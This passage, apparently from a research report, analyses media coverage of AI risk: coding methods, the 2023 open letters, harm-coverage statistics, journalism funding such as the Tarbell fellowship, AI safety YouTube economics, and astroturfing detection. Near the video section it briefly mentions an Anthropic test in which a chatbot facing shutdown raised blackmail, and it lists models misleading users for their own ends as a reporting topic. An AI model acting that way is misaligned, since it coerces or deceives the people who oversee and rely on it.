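Human and automated coding of the same newspapers can give very different results. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) used both on Swiss, German, British and American papers. Their human coders attributed 3.2% of the framings to politicians, while the software classed 32.8% of the voices as politicians. The human figure is much more believable, because the software counted people whose names were the subject of a sentence, and an article can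 describe what a minister did without reporting anything the minister said. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) briefly tried a language model on Swedish opinion articles, found its coding of risk unreliable, and relied on three human readers.

Researchers can also let software sort the texts into topics instead of using a codebook, as Farrell did with texts on climate change. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) did this with 371,312 newspaper articles and nearly 1.4 million Twitter posts, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals about the results. They identified three main disputes: how people should build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow or speed up its development. This approach can find framings that a codebook would miss, but researchers still have to decide what each topic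 means.

### Linking speakers who agree

Discourse network analysis shows who is making the arguments. For each statement in the news, a coder records the speaker, the claim, the date, and whether the speaker supports or rejects it. *Automated extraction of discourse networks from large volumes of media data* (Angst, Müller and Walker, 2025) showed how software can do this coding. Here is an invented example with three speakers and three claims.

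| Speaker | AI could cause extinction | Governments should license the most powerful models | Present harms matter more than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Supports | Supports | Rejects |
| Company chief | Supports | Supports | No statement |
| Ethics researcher | Rejects | Supports | Supports |

The analyst draws a line between two speakers whenever they take the same side on a claim. The safety researcher and the company chief agree on two claims, so their line has a strength of two. The ethics researcher agrees with each of them only about licensing, so those lines have a strength of one. Subtracting disagreements makes the pattern clearer. The safety researcher and the company chief stay at two, the company chief and the ethics researcher fall to zero, and the two researchers fall to minus one. With hundreds of speakers, the analyst uses software to find clusters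 of people joined by strong lines.

A tight cluster on the map shows that its members agree in public, but not that they have ever been in contact. The company chief might want licences because they would burden smaller rivals, while the safety researcher might want them because she fears a catastrophe. The map would look the same whether they had planned their statements together or had never met.

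The map also exaggerates the importance of people whom journalists quote often, because each extra quotation is another chance to agree with somebody. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the number of agreements between two speakers by the average number of claims they addressed. In the example, the safety researcher addressed three claims, the company chief addressed two, and they agreed on two, so their score is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8.

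### Two public statements as tests

In 2023 two non-profits organised public statements about AI risk. Both statements were openly coordinated, so nobody has to prove coordination, and researchers can focus on how the statements affected the news.

The Future of Life Institute published the first, an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, initiated it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that the letter also warned that competition pushes laboratories to cut corners on safety. The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and more than 30,000 other people added their names. The DAIR Institute, a research group, replied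 with a statement in which Timnit Gebru and her co-authors asked for attention to present harms instead.

The Center for AI Safety released the second at the end of May. Its one 22-word sentence called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* lists some of the signatories: Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a California congressman and a former president of Estonia.

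CJR's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the organisers kept the statement short because the signatories disagreed about what the threat was and how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said they hadn't wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". A discourse network built from the statement would therefore link Altman to Bengio, who two months earlier had signed the pause letter, which asked companies like Altman's to stop. A network of all 30,000 signatories of that letter would contain about 450 million pairs of people who agree, though nearly all of them are strangers to each other.

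The content analyses here give only a rough before-and-after comparison, because none was designed to isolate the effect of either statement. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared coverage on 18 large news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The monthly number of articles in their sample rose from 132 to 842. The share with some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and language of warning became three times as common. The pause letter may account for some of those warnings, since the later period includes the two months after it. That period ends on 31 May 2023, too early to show any effect of the one-sentence statement.

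Their results on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, show why share and volume should be measured separately. About 1.9% of articles mentioned it both before and after ChatGPT, but the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100, so regular readers would have come across the idea far more often. Much of the new talk of danger was about more ordinary problems, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague references to AI as a threat also roughly doubled as a share of the danger-related sentences the researchers read.

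Monthly figures from Germany come closer to testing the letter's effect on coverage. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues found that coverage in ten newspapers and magazines peaked in spring 2023. Until then, the people quoted had mostly been ordinary users of the technology or people it affected. In April, 35% of those quoted had experience of building AI, 18% were commenting on its ethics, and only 15% were users or people affected. Lüders and colleagues connect this shift to the letter and say that it didn't last. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, eight days before the date on the letter, and that release alone would have sent journalists looking for people who could explain it.

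The same German figures show no obvious effect of the extinction statement. People commenting on ethics became the largest group of experts from July to September, and the researchers knew of no AI event that could explain this. The statement came out a few weeks earlier, but that delay makes it a weak explanation.

A better test would measure the weekly share of AI coverage devoted to extinction for a few months before and after each statement, then repeat the count without articles that mention the statement itself. If the increase disappeared, newspapers had only been reporting the statement as news. If it remained, journalists or their sources were talking about AI differently in general.

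### How much of the coverage was about extinction

The broadest study, which covered 27 countries, found 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI. Of these, 50.6% covered societal harms such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal harms and rights violations, including discrimination and loss of privacy. Another 14.2% covered psychological effects, such as relying on AI too much, and 8.3% covered dangerous or abusive content. Existential risk appeared in 7.2%, and environmental damage, the least covered category, in 1.9%. An article could count in several categories. Of all 42,853 AI articles the team downloaded, including those that reported no harm, under 3% covered existential risk.

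Existential risk didn't dominate in any region. Its share was highest in Europe, at 9.0%, and about as high in the Middle East. It was 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets gave it more attention than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%). The share was much higher in right-leaning outlets in Oceania, at 23.1%, but the sample contained very few of their articles.

The same team's six-country study reports higher figures. It puts 20.0% of American articles about AI harms, and 21.4% of Israeli ones, in a category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, but that category includes chatbots that are merely unreliable. Allaham and colleagues noticed that left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about unreliable systems, while right-leaning ones concentrated on extinction and loss of control.

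Their category for discrimination and toxic content also covers different concerns on the left and right. It appeared in 36.1% of the articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. Many of the right-leaning outlets' complaints were that chatbots are biased against conservatives, while the left-leaning outlets reported on such things as mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that right-leaning outlets were more worried about racial bias.

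| Study | Articles analysed | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 that report harms | January 2022 to October 2024 | 7.2% covered existential risk |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 that report harms | January 2022 to October 2024 | 20.0% of American articles covered unsafe or unreliable systems |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 from 18 sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | 1.9% mentioned artificial general intelligence |
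| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 from four countries | November 2020 to November 2022 | Progress was the most common framing, at 35.5% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion articles | 2000 to October 2023 | Articles on short-term risks increased more than those on long-term ones |

These studies used different methods but agree closely enough to rule out the claim that extinction dominated the news as a whole. They can't rule out that it had more influence than its share of coverage suggests, because they count a front-page story and a short item on page 20 as one article each. Their data also end in October 2024 at the latest, so they don't cover 2025 or 2026.

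Many outlets in different countries covered the same harms in roughly the same proportions. Allaham and his colleagues suggest that editors may share ideas of what is newsworthy, or that the technology industry may influence them all. Commercial pressure could have a similar effect. Ryan Heath, a former Axios journalist, said in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that he wasn't surprised that negative AI stories get more clicks. Editors who each notice this will choose similar stories without speaking to one another. These counts don't measure whether donors who pay for reporting posts also affect the coverage.

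### Whom journalists quote

Critics of the AI industry make the opposite complaint, that companies dominate the news. In 2018, Brennen and colleagues concluded that businesses led the British debate. Zai and colleagues later tested this finding on newspapers from Britain and three other countries. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and framed AI in economic terms.

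In more recent counts, businesspeople and scientists are the largest groups of speakers apart from journalists. In the human coding by Zai and colleagues, journalists supplied 62.6% of the framings. Of the rest, businesspeople supplied about 36% and scientists about 31%. Speakers from politics and business were the most euphoric about AI, and campaigners, citizens and other non-scientists were the most critical. In the German study, 30.1% of the 1,247 people quoted came from companies, 29.8% from science and 12% from politics. No individual dominated, with Musk appearing 33 times and Altman 32.

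The German results support a narrower version of the complaint. Of the people with some expertise in language models, about 41% were experts in building them, mostly from AI and software companies. Only about 20% were researchers who could explain from independent study how the models work. So readers often got their technical information from people with products to sell. Opinion pages can have a different mix of authors. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 Swedish articles, and people from companies wrote 15.

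A newspaper that quotes industry leaders may also be giving space to existential risk. Altman and Hassabis run two of the largest AI developers, and both signed the extinction statement. Counting every industry quotation against the safety movement would therefore be a mistake.

### Whether extinction stories distract people

Even a few extinction stories could do damage if they made people care less about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper questions both steps and offers a simpler explanation for the hype: ChatGPT attracted investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

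*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the part of the argument that concerns the public. The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Every other participant saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

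The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was too small to be convincing once the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. Participants still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

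One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop. A big distraction effect on readers therefore looks unlikely, but a small one on this measure remains possible. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

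The experiments also showed participants only five headlines in one sitting, which is a much weaker treatment than a year of news. Participants could also rate every harm as serious without giving anything up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that about 60% of people in a 2023 poll supported a six-month pause, and they too could do so without giving anything up.

Editors and legislators do have to choose between topics. An editor who leads with extinction can't lead with a wrongful arrest that day, and a committee has time for only so many hearings. They could neglect present harms even if they, like the participants, still believed those harms were serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, institutional agendas and regulators' attention.

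The evidence about officials is thin and mixed. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the one-sentence statement in September 2023. AlgorithmWatch campaigns on the present harms of automated systems, but anyone can check the wording. It is good evidence that the statement reached the top of the Commission, though not that the Commission then neglected anything. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) studied EU policy documents and news articles and found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power, AI education, and risks from systems operating at scale. To test for distraction directly, a researcher would have to count how many hearings, investigations and staff each kind of harm received before and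 after officials took up the language of extinction.

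## Paying for journalism, video and publicity

Donors who worry about AI pay the salaries of some journalists who cover it, and they fund videos about its dangers. AI companies give money to newsrooms too. How much control a funder has depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the subject | Who edits | What the audience learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting fellowship | The programme picks AI as the beat, and the newsroom assigns stories | The newsroom | Who paid, if the newsroom discloses it |
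| Grant for a story or reporting team | The funder lists subjects, and journalists propose stories | The newsroom | Who paid, if the newsroom discloses it |
| Sponsored video | The sponsor and the creator agree on it | Usually the creator, though a contract can give the sponsor approval | The sponsor's name, but rarely who funds the sponsor |
| Fellowship for video creators | The programme sets a broad subject | The creator | Whatever the creator mentions |
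| Advocacy group's own channel | The group | The group | The group's name |
| Public relations firm | The client | The firm writes the pitch, and the journalist decides what to publish | Usually nothing about the firm |

A public relations firm's work is the hardest to trace. The firm sends journalists a story idea or offers an interview, which they can use or ignore. No money reaches the newsroom, so there is no grant to find and usually no disclosure.

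### How the Tarbell Center pays reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022, runs the fellowship that critics mention most. Its *Fellowship* page describes a year that starts with three months of full-time training in AI and journalism. Fellows then work in a newsroom for nine months, sometimes with a second year. Tarbell pays them between $75,000 and $135,000, depending on experience and city. Candidates do a work test and an interview with Tarbell before any newsroom interviews them, so editors can reject candidates but choose only from those Tarbell has already selected.

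The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Hosts have included Time, Bloomberg, The Verge, NBC News, the Guardian, the Los Angeles Times, CBS News and MIT Technology Review.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million given to Tarbell by 11 funders between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of it, Jaan Tallinn gave 8%, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or less than 1%. On the concentration measure used earlier, where 1 means a single funder, Tarbell's funding scores about 0.80, compared with 0.54 for AI safety philanthropy as a whole in 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* names some donors missing from Manifund's list of the largest, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, so Coefficient's true share may be slightly lower.

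Tarbell also publishes and gives grants. Its project Transformer, whose reporting appears in earlier sections, has its own editorial control, four staff and more than 11,000 subscribers. Experienced journalists can apply for $1,000 to $20,000 for single stories, according to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*. In October 2026 Tarbell announced a far larger fund to give newsrooms and new ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reports that Tarbell had given about $400,000 in the previous four years, and that most new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000. The first two went to an NPR reporting desk ($250,000) and to *Machine Gods* ($480,000), a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with NPR.

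Tarbell chooses which subjects it wants to fund. The priorities listed in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) include accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, and AI incidents. They also include AI's "transformative potential", China and jobs, so the list is probably broader than a safety campaigner's would be.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said that Newton had worked with Tarbell at Platformer, Newton's publication, and that Tarbell hadn't interfered with editorial decisions.

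If the firewalls work, Tarbell's funders can't change a story. But Tarbell probably has most influence through its choice of reporters, which the firewalls don't limit. An earlier call for applicants sought people concerned about the risks of advanced AI. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, posted on the EA Forum for the following round, instead asked for people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". One reason it gave for going into journalism was that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Tarbell says it doesn't select for ideology, and that could well be true. The fellows could still be more worried about AI than most reporters, because worried people are more likely to see the advertisement and apply.

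### The complaints about Tarbell and the replies

In October 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, and they described the demands as intimidation. According to Tani's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025), OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped to fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

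OpenAI was right that the funding should have been disclosed. The Center for Public Integrity's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires its newsroom to disclose the relationship whenever a story mentions a funder. The institute funded NBC's funder, not NBC itself, so such a rule may not cover it as worded, but readers would want to know. According to Tani, OpenAI complained about who had paid for the reporting, not about any error in it. Anyone could check whether the non-profits had received subpoenas, even without knowing who paid the reporter.

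The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, from late 2025, makes the broader accusation that donors were paying for reporters who then amplified the donors' fears. Its main evidence is a review of articles by the 2025 fellows, in which AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. The review didn't compare the fellows with anyone else. Reporters without Tarbell's money also cover most of the subjects it lists, including deepfakes, cheating, biased models, chatbots that encourage eating disorders, and the energy that data centres use. Only one subject on the list, models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends, is really characteristic of AI safety.

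The same article mentions The Argument, a centre-left outlet that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth" and later published several pieces critical of AI companies. This would be stronger evidence if the same columnists had been less critical of those companies before the grant.

The newspaper returned to the subject in September 2026, when Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. The claim has some support. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) notes that Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and nearly all of Tarbell's recorded money comes from Tallinn and from the grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz. A donor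 with a stake in Anthropic could in principle gain from tough reporting on OpenAI. If that were the purpose of the funding, the fellows would probably go easy on Anthropic, but Tani found that some of their work had criticised both companies.

Crosson told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' editors, though none would speak on the record. Coefficient Giving's communications director, Naina Bajekal, said the organisation was not involved in coverage decisions. She used to be executive editor of Time, which has had four Tarbell fellows. All of these people have a reason to defend the programme, but their accounts agree, and neither OpenAI's complaint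 nor the Examiner's 2025 article identifies a story that Tarbell or a donor altered.

Tani himself thought that the fellows had produced real scoops, but that editors should think twice about reporters whose salaries come from an organisation with an ideological point of view. His employer, Semafor, had hosted a fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

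### Donors with other concerns

Paying for coverage of a chosen topic is normal in non-profit news. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy*, for example, follows an Institute for Nonprofit News standard that allows donors to pay for coverage of a subject but keeps the newsroom in control of what it publishes.

The nearest equivalent to Tarbell for reporting on AI's present harms is a programme at the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports journalists. Its first four groups of AI fellows, 35 people reporting in 29 countries, covered subjects such as data centres' effects on the environment and governments' use of AI in welfare, according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network*. The programme chose nine more fellows for 2026–27, who get up to $25,000 each. The total, at most $225,000, is less than Tarbell gave one desk at NPR.

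The Pulitzer Center is at least as open as Tarbell about wanting its journalism to have effects. From 2026, each of its fellows must carry out an "impact plan" to bring the findings to affected communities and policymakers. The center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* also takes a side, accusing large technology companies of capturing the media with grants and of pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives". David Sacks, by contrast, blames such narratives on the technology industry's opponents. The objection that Tarbell's choice of subject compromises its fellows would apply equally to the Pulitzer Center.

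AI companies fund newsrooms too, but mostly for different work. Microsoft and OpenAI support a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which chose ten American news organisations for two-year placements. ProPublica used its places to hire two engineers who help reporters use AI, and says the money came from Lenfest and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Engineers don't write articles about OpenAI, so slanted coverage is less of a risk than a newsroom coming to depend on a company it covers.

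### Sponsored videos and creators' fellowships

For most of the past decade, AI safety donors paid mainly to persuade officials, academics and other elites. Their interest in popular video is newer and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer describes, deliberate. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship brought about a dozen experienced creators to Berkeley for eight weeks and required 60% of their work during the program to be about AI's effects on society. Eligible topics included workplace automation as well as catastrophe, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about jobs.

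Advocacy groups can pay established creators to reach audiences they would struggle to build themselves. The videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One of its paid collaborations received 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow received 1.8 million.

Hank Green, who made that sponsored episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, though he takes the argument seriously. In unsponsored interviews, he has spoken to critics of AI hype and to a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The sponsorship evidently brought ControlAI's subject to his viewers without changing his mind.

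Audiences may affect a video's content more than sponsors do. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the option of blackmail. After it flopped, he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

### What a minute of attention costs

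*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* by Abramovitch and Chen (2025) gives the fullest public estimate of what these videos achieve for the money. They collected viewing figures from YouTube and creators, and counted creators' unpaid time as a cost.

| Channel | Estimated cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | Mostly Open Philanthropy, with $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund |
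| Robert Miles | About $1 million over ten years | About $300,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, offset by $500,000 in revenue | Largely sponsors |
| AI Species | $200,000, half of it Spartz's time | Spartz, who earns income from the channel |
| AI in Context, one video | $126,000 | 80,000 Hours |

The estimate multiplies the time people spent watching by three scores:

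quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience score is 1 for an average person and higher for influential viewers. The fidelity score measures how well a video conveys an important message, with Miles's average video set at 1. The alignment score runs from 1, for exactly the message the funder wants to spread, to −1 for the opposite. Abramovitch and Chen assumed that viewers watched 33% of a video when they had no better data.

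They conclude that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and calculate that YouTube or Super Bowl advertising buys about eight ordinary minutes per dollar.

That comparison overstates the videos' advantage, because much of the difference comes from the scores. Miles's videos had about 31.6 million minutes of viewing for roughly $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar, which is about four times as much as advertising. Scoring his audience at 12 raises the figure to about 380. They chose that score partly because about 50 people they asked all named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Those are good reasons to think his viewers matter to the field, but they don't show that each one is worth 12 other people.

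The underlying data were also questionable. Michaël Trazzi, who makes short videos about AI, replied that they had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch defended the cost figure because he had counted everyone's unpaid time, but accepted that the post probably contained mistakes. Trazzi also said that people watch far less than 33% of a long podcast, with an average of 12% on his most viewed ones.

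Both authors have an interest in the answer. Chen works at Manifund, which funds AI safety videos, and Abramovitch helps to distribute its money. Introducing the post on Manifund's Substack, Chen wrote that they might fund more videos and could run a fellowship for creators at a place called Mox. Mox later advertised a paid three-month programme for 20 creators and claimed that a dollar buys about 120 minutes of viewing. Chen and Abramovitch were open about all this and published their spreadsheet so that others could change the scores.

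The alignment score also shows how funding can affect what gets made without anyone interfering with individual videos. A funder that followed the formula would give nothing to a video arguing that fears about AI are exaggerated, however good it was. Creators who knew this would have a reason to avoid making such videos, even without instructions.

### How to test whether the money changes the story

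The before-and-after test for grants also works for reporters. A researcher would compare fellows' work with their own work from before the fellowship and with that of colleagues on the same beat.

Suppose 30% of fellows' AI stories concern loss of control or extinction, compared with 12% of their colleagues' stories. If the figures before the fellowship were 25% and 10%, the gap grew from 15 points to 18, and the fellowship can explain only about three of those points. The researcher should also record whom each story quotes and how it treats Anthropic, since a donor's interests could affect either without changing the topic.

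The comparison is difficult because many fellows are beginners with little earlier work, and they get a new employer and a new beat when the funding starts. Editors may also give them stories about AI risk because Tarbell has trained them to cover it. With only 16 fellows in 2025, the test would detect only a large effect. It would help to follow former fellows who stay at the same newsroom after Tarbell stops paying, because the funding changes while the editor and the beat stay the same. Tarbell could also choose at random between similar proposals for its small story grants and compare what the successful and unsuccessful applicants publish.

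The Examiner's 2025 review did neither comparison, and in its published replies to the newspaper and to Semafor, Tarbell relied on its rules rather than data about fellows' articles. So neither side has shown whether the money changes individual stories. Its effect on the amount of coverage is easier to see. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, and might well have had one fewer AI reporter without Tarbell. But the fellowships may not increase coverage across journalism as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger whose generally favourable review of Tarbell appears on Manifund's page, doubted that people who want to cover AI need fellowships, given how much technology reporting there already is.

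Better disclosure wouldn't show whether funding changed a story. NBC disclosed that the Future of Life Institute helped to fund the reporter's fellowship, which would be true whether the institute had demanded the story or had never heard of it. Disclosure can also draw attention to the wrong donor. The institute's link matters to readers because the story is about the institute, but Coefficient Giving has given Tarbell about 150 times as much money and so has far more power over whether Tarbell survives. Finding out whether money changed a particular story would require the drafts, the editor's messages and the reporter's account, including of any stories that the reporter proposed and the newsroom turned down.

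## Detecting organised posting on social media

Social media is well suited to astroturfing, which is organised or paid advocacy presented as spontaneous public opinion. Sponsored videos usually name their sponsor, but a paid post on X often looks exactly like an unpaid opinion. There is rarely a grant record or tax return to check, so researchers who suspect astroturfing usually have to start from the posts themselves.

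The standard detection method works well on large groups of fake accounts that governments run. The best-known accusations about AI policy mostly concern real people with big followings who may have taken money to attack a bill, which is harder to detect.

### From posts to clusters

The method has five steps.

1. Collect the posts on a subject over a set period, with their authors, times and links.
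2. Compare the posts in pairs for similar wording, shared links and closeness in time.
3. Join two accounts if they posted unusually similar things within a short window, preferably more than once.
4. As a null model, repeat the comparison on similarly active people who were posting about the same subject without any known arrangement.
5. Read the posts in any cluster that is much denser than the null model, because software can't tell a group of friends from a payroll.

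To compare the wording of posts, researchers can use cosine similarity, the measure used in Farrell's climate study. Identical texts score 1. The posts "bill strips Trump of power" and "bill strips Trump of authority" each have five words and share four, so they score 4 ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8.

That score can overstate the evidence of copying, because nearly every post about a bill contains the word "bill". The researcher can correct for this by giving rare words more weight, as the software that compares state bills does. Suppose "bill" and "of" get a weight of 0.1, "Trump" 0.2, "strips" 1.5, and "power" and "authority" 2 each. The score falls to 0.37, because the posts differ on one of their two heavily weighted words.

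A wide time window catches people who are reacting to the same news, and a narrow one misses campaigns whose organisers ask people to post at some point that day. *Who's in the Gang?* (Weber and Neumann, 2020) proposed a version of this method that uses only time windows, the accounts' interactions and other metadata, so it can link accounts that never use the same words.

### How well the method works on known campaigns

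Measuring the method's errors requires a campaign whose members are already known. South Korea's secret service ran one such campaign, using fake accounts to influence the country's 2012 elections, and investigators later found the account names on agents' laptops. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) combines this campaign with others that Twitter (now X) had disclosed, for a total of 46.

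Their rule linked two accounts if they posted the same message within one minute of each other, or if they retweeted the same message within a minute of each other at least ten times. In the disclosed campaigns with more than 50,000 tweets, the rule found 74% of the accounts on average. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's campaign aimed at Americans, it found over 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users.

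The comparison groups make these results more convincing. Schoch and his colleagues compared the fake accounts with random users in the target country who tweeted about as often, and with a second group who had also used the campaign's hashtags. Users drawn from all of Twitter would have been a weaker comparison. They would rarely post the same message, if only because they speak different languages. The researchers also examined a genuine German campaign in which people encouraged one another to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Some of its participants coordinated openly, but they posted matching messages about as rarely as the random users did.

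Schoch and colleagues attribute the difference to the incentives of hired staff. Staff who don't care about a cause save effort by pasting the same text into several accounts. They also tend to post during office hours, while ordinary users are more active in the evening.

Twitter might have used a similar technique to find its campaigns, which would make the method's success partly circular. The South Korean case avoids this problem because the account names came from the laptops.

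When organised accounts are rare, a method that wrongly flags only 1% of innocent accounts can still flag more innocent accounts than organised ones. Suppose 100,000 accounts discuss a bill and 100 of them belong to a campaign. A method with the Russian case's error rates would find about 80 of the campaign's accounts but would also flag about 1,000 innocent ones. Only about 7% of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign.

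Researchers also disagree about the right comparison group. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) found that ordinary political communities show some of the same patterns as disinformation campaigns. It recommends treating coordination as a spectrum, because a yes-or-no test can exaggerate the number of accounts in a campaign. Schoch and his colleagues object that this study's comparison groups included members of Congress and the British Parliament, whose staff often run their accounts. Such politicians are a poor match for the private citizens a fake campaign imitates, but they are probably a better match for professional influencers, who also post partisan messages as part of their job.

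A negative result does not rule out coordination either. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* compared how often accounts shared the same links almost simultaneously. Earlier Chinese and Iranian campaigns showed little or no such behaviour compared with the baseline, although later ones did. Influencers could be even harder to detect, because they have reputations to protect and a reason to put a client's message in their own words.

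### The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

The main investigations of paid influencers in AI policy come from Model Republic, a publication of The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that monitors AI companies and campaigns for what it considers responsible development. More than a year ago, in a discussion of a funding request on Manifund (*The Midas Project*), director Tyler Johnston said the organisation had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants. Its largest institutional grant until then was $31,000 from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund.

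The Midas Project says it takes no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, and no money from their leaders. As worded, this rule doesn't cover early investors in Anthropic such as Tallinn. OpenAI also subpoenaed the group, along with other non-profits, as Johnston discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The group therefore has reasons to look for misconduct by the industry, and if it reported no similar campaigns by safety groups, that would not show that there were none. However, it quotes posts with their authors and times, so others can check much of its evidence.

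Its first case concerned the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced the bill in December 2025, and it got little public attention. On 14 January 2026, Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The next day, conservative influencers began attacking the bill on X.

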